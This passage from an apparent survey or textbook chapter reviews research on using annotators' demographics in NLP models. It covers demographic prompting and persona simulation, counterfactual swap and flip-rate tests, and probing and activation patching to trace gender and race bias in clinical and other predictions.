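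The results support this explanation more strongly together than separately. On its own, the failure on new annotators could mean that a few hundred people are too few to learn group patterns from. The gains for unique profiles could also arise because people with rare profiles, such as older women with graduate degrees, have had experiences that affect their judgements more, a possibility the paper itself raises. The annotator split makes that less likely but can't exclude it, because a new person with a rare profile may have a combination that the model never saw. A more direct test would give each annotator someone else's profile and keep it fixed throughout training and testing. If the gains remained, the meaning of the attributes could not explain them.

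### Studies in which demographics helped

Other researchers have reported that demographics are useful, sometimes more so than IDs. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) fine-tuned a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to predict how offensive individual people found online comments, from 0 to 4. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

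| Added to the text | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey asked about people's experience of online content, for example whether they considered toxic comments a problem.

The poor result for IDs may be specific to this setup. Each annotator had labelled only about 20 comments, less than half as many as in Orlikowski and colleagues' data, so the model had little to learn each person's habits from. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest that their model made poor use of an arbitrary number because it was pretrained on ordinary text. The main comparison is with *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which used the same ratings. Its system predicts how individual annotators would judge a comment, then assembles a "jury" with whatever demographic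 make-up the user chooses. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the system as joining separate numerical representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups. Fleisig and colleagues report that adding IDs to demographics lowered that system's error from 0.81 to 0.61, while their own model's error, with the same attributes, rose from 0.77 to 0.80. IDs therefore helped a great deal in an architecture that represents each annotator separately, but not in one that read the ID as text.

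In Fleisig and colleagues' study, demographics may also have improved predictions by identifying individual annotators. The original data had no IDs, so the researchers assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of those sets belonged to more than one annotator, so the description given to their most accurate model nearly always fit only one person. They also split the data by example, so the model had probably seen most test annotators in training.

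The results for single attributes fit the same explanation. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, no better than the text alone, and gender, age and education each gave errors between 0.98 and 1.0. These attributes improved predictions only in combination, which is also when they begin to identify individuals. Real interactions between attributes could also produce this pattern. Since knowing someone's gender should not make predictions worse than using the text alone, some of these differences probably come from unstable training.

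More recently, in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue for combining attributes. They say an earlier study by Orlikowski's group found no benefit from demographics because it used one attribute at a time and gave the model too little data per annotator. Their method uses all the recorded attributes, including political ideology and income. During training, it moves the representations of two annotators closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they disagree. On hate speech, its F1 was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator and no demographics.

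But Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text. Of the 2,316 annotators in their hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so the model had seen nearly all the test annotators in training. Training representations on which annotators agree with each other could also strengthen the link between a rare profile and the labeling habits of the person who has it. The new method's advantage also depends on the text encoder. With RoBERTa, it scored 0.710 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.702 and 0.613 for a model that saw only the text and was trained on majority labels.

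Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for conditions that might explain such mixed results. In hate speech data, demographics were more useful when annotators disagreed little in the training set but a lot in the test set, when there was enough training data, and when the two sets overlapped more demographically. That overlap would help both a model that had learned group patterns and one that used profiles as identifiers. Their model starts with the text and uses demographics to adjust the prediction mainly where the text leaves it uncertain.

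### Weak group patterns

Demographic groups can still rate texts differently. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each attribute could explain in three datasets. No single attribute explained more than 6.2%. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and the rates for pairs of annotators from the same group and from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

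Effects of this size make little difference to predictions about individuals but can matter for predictions of group averages. Suppose that group membership accounts for 5% of the variance in ratings of a text, and personal differences and noise for the other 95%. Knowing the group effect exactly then removes only 5% of the squared error in predicting one person's rating. For the average of 30 people from the same group, the variance from personal differences and noise shrinks to 95/30, or about 3.2, while the group variance stays at 5. Knowing the group effect then removes about 60% of the squared error.

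Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained models. Adding a demographic profile slightly lowered F1 for individual judgements, from 0.357 to 0.355, or to 0.351 if the model also had to reason about how the annotator's background might affect the judgement. But the squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who found a text offensive fell from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 with the reasoning. Models that were only prompted also improved on this measure, and they can't have recognised annotators by their profiles, because they had not been trained on the annotators' ratings.

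Part of the improvement may come simply from the profile making the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the text has no reason to change its yes-or-no answer from one annotator to the next, so its average tends towards 0 or 1. Varied answers can bring the average closer to the real share even if the model is wrong about which groups object. The researchers therefore also checked the direction of the shifts. With explicit reasoning, the models recovered some of the groups' general tendencies, but for reactions specific to one text and one group, the best models were less than four percentage points better than chance.

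These results narrow Orlikowski and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. A profile is of little use for predicting how a particular stranger will rate a text, but it may help estimate how many people in a large group will object to it.

### When the group determines too much

The opposite failure is to make group differences much larger than they are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They prompted the models without fine-tuning them and limit their claims to that setting.

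Their measure is the share of the variation in answers that a grouping explains:

η² = variance between groups / total variance

The share of variation in answers that group membership explains is 0 if the groups have the same average, and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer and the groups differ. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variation in whether people thought men should work and women should look after the home. In the models' answers, they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

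A model can produce such a result even if it gets every group's average right. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.8 and 2.2 on a four-point question, so the variance between them is 0.09. If the variance within each group is 0.81, η² is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. If the model makes members of each group answer almost alike, so that the variance within groups falls to 0.05, η² rises to 0.09/0.14, or 64%. The models in this study also exaggerated the differences between group averages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the most and least favourable groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey.

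The questions about gender roles and banks are extreme cases. Across questions and groupings on the American survey, the median difference between a model's η² and the human η² ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. The direction of the difference was consistent, however, and the larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

Relying more on demographics did not make the models more accurate about individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer.

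### What fine-tuning on a small sample changes

In principle, fine-tuning on real answers should counteract this exaggeration. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement but the model assigns that answer a probability of 95%, its average loss is about 1.23, compared with 0.67 at the correct 60%. Training on a representative sample therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the actual split of opinion within the group.

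Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, provide some evidence from an experiment rather than an opinion survey. In the experiment, 929 American adults played robbers. They estimated the chances that new security protected one beach, the other or both, and then chose which to rob, if either. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from a quarter of the participants in one, four or all eight versions of the experiment, with the smallest sample being about 30 people.

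Before fine-tuning, the model gave only 19 different combinations of the three estimates in 929 simulations, while the participants gave 340. The fine-tuned versions gave between 244 and 374. The distance between the simulated and human distributions of beliefs also fell by at least half. The original model almost always robbed the beach it rated most likely to be protected, which people did 24.7% of the time. After fine-tuning on all eight versions, the model did so about 24% of the time.

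Fine-tuning thus restored much of the missing variety, but apparently not by teaching the model how groups differ. Adding demographic information made no meaningful difference to how well the simulated beliefs matched the human ones. The match remained closest for white participants, even when the researchers sampled equal numbers from each ethnic group where possible.

The simulated data also remained unreliable for testing hypotheses. In the human data, 13 of 22 regression coefficients (estimates of how one factor relates to another) were statistically significant. The best fine-tuned model reproduced ten of them with the right sign but produced three significant results that the human data did not support. Because the researchers did not measure η² by demographic group, the study does not show how far fine-tuning would correct the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found.

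### Whom demographic prompting helps

Adding a demographic profile to a prompt can make a model's predictions worse for some groups, and an average over all groups can hide this. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. For each text, they compared a model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings a demographic group actually gave, once with that group's profile in the prompt and once without it.

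Without a profile, the models generally matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile had almost no average effect on instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. But it moved their predictions slightly closer to white annotators' ratings and away from Black annotators' ratings. The error grew most for offensiveness, where the Black profile moved predictions about 0.3 of a rating point further from Black annotators' real ratings. A profile that specified a Black woman increased the error slightly more.

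For each group, the next table shows how far the group's average rating is from the average for all annotators and how far the group's profile shifted the models' ratings. Both are in points on the five-point scale.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Offensiveness, white annotators | −0.07 | −0.10 |
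| Intimacy, Black annotators | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.11 | +0.12 |

Women rated offensiveness almost the same as everyone else, but the models predicted higher ratings for them. Black annotators did give higher ratings, but the models overestimated the difference by about 0.1 of a point, which is too little to explain all of the harm. The instruction-tuned models already tended to rate comments as too offensive, and any upward shift made this worse. The models' politeness ratings started too low, so upward shifts brought them closer to people's ratings even when the shifts misrepresented the group.

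By contrast, a profile improved the match for every group on average in the corresponding base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. This comparison of 11 model pairs suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the unequal effect, but it can't show which part of that training is responsible.

Longer profiles do not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks and five models. If attributes helped at all, agreement with human annotators was usually highest with one to three of them and lower with the full set. On toxicity, Mistral's agreement score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and adding race lowered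 Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

The advantage of short profiles partly reflects selection. Eight attributes give 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full set, so short profiles have many more chances to produce a high score by luck. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 sets of four and the scores did not peak there. A prompted model has no earlier ratings to connect with the description, so a longer profile only gives it more associations from pretraining to apply. For a model fine-tuned on the same annotators' ratings, however, each added attribute makes it easier to identify the annotator.

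## Testing a model by changing the attribute

The simplest way to find out whether a trained model uses an attribute is to change the attribute and see whether the prediction changes. These tests don't require access to the model's weights, and most don't require correct labels. They can show that a prediction depends on the attribute, but not whether it should.

### Swaps and flip rates

To make a counterfactual swap in a persona line, the tester replaces one value, such as "a woman" with "a man". In running text, the tester must edit every word that reveals the attribute and leave the rest unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, makes the swap in two ways. The main version changes the patient's gender and first name. The other changes only the gender, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The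 audit excludes pregnancy, prostate complaints and other conditions for which a swap would be implausible.

The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label differs between the two versions. The table illustrates this with the earlier attorney classifier's predictions for five invented biographies. With its 70/30 skew, the classifier multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 7/3 for a man and divides them by 7/3 for a woman.

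| Chance of "attorney" from content alone | Man's version | Woman's version | Label changes at a 50% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5% | No |
| 40% | 61% | 22% | Yes |
| 60% | 78% | 39% | Yes |
| 80% | 90% | 63% | No |
| 97% | 99% | 93% | No |

Two of the five labels change, so the flip rate is 40%. The predicted probability changes by an average of 25 percentage points. The log-odds change by the same amount for every biography, 2 × log(7/3), or about 1.69.

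The flip rate and the average change in probability depend on the test examples as well as the model. If the test set held only the last two biographies, the flip rate would be zero and the average change in probability would be 16 points, but the change in log-odds would still be 1.69. Matton and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a shortcut by the average change in log-odds, and treat a shortcut as weak if this average is below 0.5. The average equals λ(man) − λ(woman) under the independence assumption described earlier. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models.

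The tester also has to decide whether to keep the sign of each change when averaging. Random changes cancel out in a signed average, but so do real effects that run in opposite directions for different examples. An average of absolute changes keeps both the real effects and the random changes.

### Deletion, attribute-only inputs and shuffling

In a deletion test, the tester removes the attribute and compares the new prediction with the original. Together with a swap, this can show which value the model defaults to. If a biography with the gender removed scores the same as the man's version and well above the woman's, the model defaults to a man. Deletion may leave other cues in place. In Sakib and colleagues' study of hospital notes, for example, deleting the mentions of alcohol removed only part of the excess errors for drinkers. An input with a missing field may also be unlike anything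 in the training data, which can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

An attribute-only input includes the attribute but none of the evidence. If attorneys and paralegals are equally common, the classifier above should predict "attorney" with 70% probability when the only information is that the person is a man, and with 30% probability for a woman. The test shows what the model predicts from the attribute alone, which the tester can compare with real rates. It doesn't show how much the attribute affects the prediction when the input also includes evidence, and a one-line input may be too unusual for the output to be informative.

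Random shuffling keeps the same attribute values in the test set but reassigns them among the examples. The tester then measures how far accuracy falls, which requires correct labels. In the earlier set of 200 biographies of attorneys and nurses, shuffling the genders should lower the accuracy of the gender-only rule from 90% to about 50%, but it doesn't change the accuracy of a model that ignores gender.

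Shuffling works best when the attribute has its own field, because a shuffled gender can contradict the pronouns in a text. A drop in accuracy after shuffling also doesn't show that the model learned a group pattern, because a model that uses profiles to identify individual raters, as in the annotation studies, would lose accuracy too.

### Flips caused by chance or wording

Some labels change even when the attribute has no effect, because a model that samples its answers can give different ones to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this with a clinical agent, a model that assesses patients, orders tests and prescribes drugs over several steps. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate varied by decision, between 2.2% for moving a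 patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

They also worked out how this noise combines with a real effect. If a model takes an action with probability p₁ for one version of a case and p₂ for the other, and runs once on each, then

expected flip rate = ½(f₁ + f₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

where f = 2p(1 − p) is how often two runs on the same version disagree. Suppose the agent sends men to intensive care in 20% of runs and women, with the same symptoms, in 30%. The two noise rates are 32% and 42%, which average 37%, and the squared difference is 1%. The expected flip rate is therefore 38%, so a ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point to it.

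The direction of the flips is more informative than their rate. In this example, the agent sends only the woman to intensive care in 24% of pairs and only the man in 14%. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing for this imbalance, because a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of equal treatment.

Turning off random sampling eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models run locally. A model accessed through an online service still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuned models with a prediction head should have very little noise of this kind, because they compute the label's probability directly.

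A model's answers can also change with any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender swap alone gave no evidence that the model was particularly sensitive to gender.

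The rewording has to change about as much text as the swap. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%.

They then used rewordings of matching size to repeat an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, and none of those involved swapping or removing gender. The method can detect a strong effect, since swapping the gender and asking "Is this patient male?" changed 87% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. But the study used only 100 patient descriptions, and some rewordings may have altered the medical meaning, so it could have missed a modest gender effect.

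*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 20 random word substitutions of the same length as the control for each case. A swap counts as a win if it changes the decision and at least one of the random substitutions does not. The study treats a win rate above 55% as evidence of a systematic effect. Since only swaps that change the decision can win, the flip rate must also be above 55%, a threshold that would miss most of the effects described here.

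### Three tests of prompted models in BELIEFSIM

Borah and colleagues ran three tests of whether models rely on demographics when they predict who will believe a news claim. Their data come from 318 people who judged three claims each and 409 people who judged the same 100 claims. Each prompt gave one attribute with two possible values, such as rural or urban.

The first test swaps the attribute on ordinary claims. A high flip rate on this test may be appropriate, because the groups may differ. The second test uses only claims where the two groups gave the same mix of "true" and "false" answers, so the attribute carries no information about the answer.

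The third test uses incomplete evidence. The prompts contain statements about the persona's beliefs, taken from the group's most common answers in the World Values Survey. The researchers removed 70% of these statements and compared the model's predictions with and without the attribute.

The table shows the flip rates on matched claims, with education on ordinary claims for comparison.

| Model | Gender | Living area | Age | Education | Education, ordinary claims |
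|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 2.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.7% | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7.1% | 17.5% | 2.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.3% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 32.5% |

Changing the persona's education changed a third of Llama-3-8B's predictions on matched claims but none of Qwen2.5-14B's. Llama-3-8B's predictions changed about as often on matched claims as on ordinary ones, so it seems to have used education even on claims where education makes no difference.

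These rates come from very few cases. All the matched rates for age and education are multiples of 1/36, so each of those sets appears to contain 36 cases. Llama-3-8B's 33.3% would then be 12 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 50%. A result of 0 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The difference between 33.3% and 0% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the difference between 0% and 2.8% is a single case. If several cases involve the same claim, the uncertainty is even greater.

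The second test is the most direct check for a shortcut, but it depends on how well the claims are matched. If only a few people from each group judged a claim, the groups may have agreed by chance, and a model that reflected their real difference would look biased. A flip can also come from a true pattern rather than a false stereotype. If less educated people believe more false claims on average, a model may apply that pattern to a claim where it doesn't hold. The prediction is still wrong for that claim, but the remedy would be for the model to learn when education matters.

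In the third test, adding education changed between 2.4% (Mistral-7B) and 11.8% (DeepSeek-7B) of predictions. The rate for Llama-3-8B was only 5.4%, but this isn't enough to show that beliefs had largely replaced education. Adding an attribute should usually have a smaller effect than swapping it, because a swap moves a persona from one group to the other, while an addition only states the persona's group. The belief statements also come from the group's own survey answers, so they may indicate the persona's group even without the attribute.

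Using the attribute often did not improve accuracy. When it was the only information about the person, average accuracy fell slightly on both datasets. When models also had 30% of the belief statements, adding the attribute improved Qwen's accuracy for all four attributes, but the effects on most other models were mixed or negative.

### What a low flip rate can hide

Changing the attribute can shift a model's probabilities systematically even when few labels change. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, which they had not fine-tuned, whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The gender swap changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because the model was very confident about most biographies. In a borderline case, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor"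 from 50% to 38%. One of Borah and colleagues' fine-tuned models changed none of its labels, although its probabilities changed by 4.3 points on average.

A low flip rate can also mean that the swap left a proxy in place. If the tester changes "she" to "he" but leaves the name of a women's college, a model that relies on the college may give the same answer. The two versions of the swap in EQUITRIAGE can help detect when a first name is acting as a proxy. If changing both the name and the stated gender causes many more flips than changing the stated gender alone, the name has its own effect. That effect may not be only about gender, because a new name can also suggest a different ethnicity or age.

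A model may mention an attribute in its explanation even when changing that attribute doesn't change the label. Borah and colleagues found that Mistral-7B referred to education in its explanations for all 36 matched education cases, although none of its labels changed. It described an educated person in one case as "less likely to believe in such a sensational and unsubstantiated claim", and someone without a completed education in another as less able to make an informed judgement. We can't tell from the flip rate whether these stereotypes influenced the labels or only the explanations.

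Finally, a model can have a low flip rate because it ignores the person. Mistral-7B had the lowest flip rates on ordinary claims, all below 1%, but on the smaller dataset it predicted people's judgements correctly only about 56% of the time. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect score on a swap test but fails to simulate different people.

### Comparing a shift with a real difference

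Where groups really differ, changing the attribute should change the model's output. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents with 263 human ones. It changes one field in a simulated respondent's profile (gender, job role or education), measures the average shift in the simulated scores, and divides it by the standard deviation of the human scores. This puts the shift on the same scale as the observed difference between the human groups.

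The study also calculates a more common effect size, which divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary between simulated people. This can mislead because a model whose output shifts by the same tiny amount for everyone gets a very large effect size. With 100 simulated people, random variation between runs alone also produces an effect size of about 0.09.

Even the human difference is an imperfect benchmark. University graduates also differ from other people in income, occupation and age, but a swap changes only the education field. A faithful model could therefore show a smaller shift than the raw difference between the groups.

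Suppose that 12% of one group and 7% of another have diabetes. A model given only a patient's group should predict those two rates, which differ by 0.59 in log-odds. If swapping the group changes the log-odds by 3, the model is greatly exaggerating the difference. But once the patient's notes include weight, blood sugar and family history, the appropriate shift may be well below 0.59, because those facts can explain part of the gap. To find the right shift, researchers would need outcomes for people from different groups with similar medical evidence.

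### Demographics in diabetes prediction

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that their language models predicted type 2 diabetes somewhat better when the prompt included the patient's demographics. To test whether the improvement came from real risk factors or from shortcuts, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the attribute-only prompts described earlier.

In the United States, diagnosed diabetes is most common among Black adults, followed by Hispanic and Asian adults, and least common among white adults. Men have a higher risk than women. The model's answers contradicted each other on both points, and one answer falsely cited the CDC, the US public health agency, for the claim that white Americans have the highest rate.

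These contradictions are good evidence that the model's general statements about risk are unreliable. They are weaker evidence of why demographics improved its predictions, because a model can write inconsistent explanations and still use an attribute consistently when making predictions from a patient's notes. The answers also don't show what the researchers' smaller, fine-tuned model learned from its training data. A more direct test would change the attribute in the full notes, run the fine-tuned model on both versions, and compare the shift in its predictions with real outcomes.

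For their test sets, they matched each patient who later developed diabetes with one who did not but who had almost the same estimated risk based on age, gender and race. In the data from a private hospital, this reduced the difference in average age between the two groups from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.004. On such a test set, as on BELIEFSIM's matched claims, the attributes alone barely predict the outcome. Any improvement from including them would have to come mainly from chance or from how they change the meaning of the medical evidence. For example, the same blood sugar reading might imply a different risk at 30 than at 70.

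Including demographics also changed which groups the models flagged as at risk. In the private hospital's data, it widened the gaps between men and women and between racial groups. In a public set of intensive-care records, it narrowed the gender gap but moved the racial gaps in different directions. If the models had learned only stable risk factors, we might expect more similar effects, although the two hospitals had very different patients.

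### Demographics in medical explanations

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined models' free-text explanations as well as their answers. They gave six models 150 questions from a medical licensing exam dataset, once unchanged and once with each of six opening phrases that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of the 5,400 answers to questions with an added description, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the same model's answer to the unchanged question.

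That figure doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and the study did not subtract the changes that would occur without an added phrase. Adding a phrase also changes the wording. Comparing the answers for Black and white men, for example, would have controlled for this better than comparing each with the answers to a question without an added phrase.

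The descriptions could also contradict the question. If a question did not begin with the patient's age in the expected form, the software added an age of 45, so one prompt described "a 45-year-old white male" and then a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, changed its answer for four of the six descriptions. In two of its new explanations, it favoured a tumour over multiple sclerosis. The false age is a plausible reason for the change, because multiple sclerosis often begins in young adulthood.

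The study also reports how often each model's answers changed, from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 20.3%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

To measure changes in the explanations, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. They then calculated

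explanation drift = 1 − average cosine similarity

over all 21 pairs of the seven explanations for a question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. Average drift ranged from 0.169 for MedGemma to 0.462 for OpenBioLLM. But a model can express the same reasoning in different words, and the study did not measure the drift between repeated runs of an identical prompt. In its example of a robust case, where all seven answers agreed, the drift was 0.22. In the contradictory double-vision case, it was only slightly higher, at 0.26.

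The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare each new explanation with the original and flag unsupported assumptions about the patient's group. It flagged 3,128 of the 5,400 explanations, or 58%, almost three times the share of answers that changed. MedGemma changed its answers least often but still averaged 3.7 flags for every six explanations.

This may mean that many stereotypes appear in explanations without affecting the answer, as with Mistral-7B's comments about education. It could also mean that GPT-4o mini flagged too much. It placed 1,932 of its flags in a general "other" category, and no clinician checked whether the flagged reasoning was unsupported. The flags can help clinicians decide which explanations to review first, but they do not measure how often the models stereotype patients.

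## Tracing and removing demographic information inside the model

Swapping an attribute in the input shows whether a model's answer depends on it, but not where in the model that happens. Researchers who have the model's weights can investigate this by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token of a text. A probe can show that an attribute is readable from these numbers. To show that the model uses the attribute, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

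### Reading an attribute with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a person's gender, from activations. Researchers run texts with known genders through the model and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe on some of the texts and test it on the rest, without changing the model itself. A linear probe computes

p(woman | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are trained weights, and σ converts the score to a probability.

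A probe can accurately predict gender from a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on gender. Suppose a prediction head chooses between "attorney" and "paralegal", with log-odds of u · h plus a constant, where h is the activation vector. If the activations for men and women differ by a vector d, changing the gender shifts the log-odds by u · d. A large d makes the probe accurate, but the prediction doesn't change if u is at right angles to d. A head that had fully learned the 95% skew described earlier would have a u · d of about 5.9.

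A real model can encode information many layers before using it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe read expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only around layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations.

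*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the activations of Mistral-7B with real American survey data on 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. In some attention heads (components that move information between tokens), groups with similar opinions had similar activations, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in other models, which exaggerated the differences between groups.

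Predictions from a probe on one of these heads were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave even closer predictions. The probe had apparently learned more about how people in general answer each question than about how groups differ.

If intervening along a probe's direction doesn't change a model's answers, the model may still use the attribute, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier research had found a direction that does change the answers. A probe whose direction has no effect there must have found the wrong one.

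### First language and essay scores

GPT-4o's weights are not public, but researchers can ask the model to guess a writer's demographic attributes. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave it 5,592 essays by American school students. In separate sessions, it guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

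GPT-4o gave a definite answer about first language for nearly every essay, and on average 82% of those answers were correct. But 90% of the writers were native speakers, and on five of the six topics, calling everyone a native speaker would have been more accurate. On the sixth, which had two-thirds of the non-native writers, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for calling everyone a native speaker. It answered "uncertain" about gender for 92% of the essays.

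When GPT-4o had correctly identified a writer's first language, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had been wrong or uncertain, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. In a regression, the same pattern was clear on three topics, reversed on one, and unclear on the other two.

This association doesn't show that GPT-4o used the writers' first language when it scored the essays. An essay with many second-language features may be both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score. The guess itself can't have influenced the score, because the model produced them in separate sessions. The researchers also only prompted GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from fine-tuning on scored essays.

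### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one input to another to see what changes. To test where a model represents a patient's gender, researchers

1. run a source text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the activations for "Male" at one layer,
2. run a different text, such as a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis,
3. replace the activations at one token and layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue,
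4. compare the output with what the model produces without the replacement.

If the description changes from a woman to a man, the activations at a given layer and token can affect the patient's gender in the output. Repeating the procedure for every layer and token shows where the effect is strongest.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. Without patching, 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients in the model's output were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For hepatitis B, 74% of the patients in its output were Asian, compared with about 21% of real adult patients.

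To find where gender mattered, they measured

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after patching. The score is 1 if patching makes "Male" certain. It was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease name. Copying the activations at normal strength did little for multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, but doubling them turned every generated patient into a man without noticeably harming the text.

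The researchers could also take the "male" activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer. These activations affected the model's output outside medicine too. In 25 of 26 sentences about people in stereotypically female jobs, such as a nurse who "was fired because", the model switched from "she" to "he".

Race was harder to change, and the effect came from several parts of the model. Patching as many as 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better, but many patients still did not have the intended race.

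The researchers then tested the model on two clinical tasks. In the first, the model read 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and judged whether each patient was at risk of depression. To compare genders, the researchers removed gendered words from the summaries and assigned a gender by patching. In the second, the model listed a patient's possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

| | Gender | Race |
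|---|---|---|
| Layers where patching had most effect | 18 | 4 and 18–20 |
| Outputs that stated the assigned attribute | 94–96% | 76–79% |
| Gap in depression risk after patching | 3.5 points higher for women | 8.25 points higher for Black than white patients |
| Gap when the prompt stated the attribute | 3.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Gap in average rank of the correct diagnosis | 0.24 places | 0.08 places |

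The gaps in depression risk varied considerably between the four prompts, with a spread of ±2.2 points for gender and ±5.8 for race. The race gap was almost twice as large after patching as when the prompt stated the patient's race. The doubled activations may have been stronger than any an ordinary note produces, so the smaller gap is probably a better guide to normal use. The diagnosis results come from only one case for each attribute.

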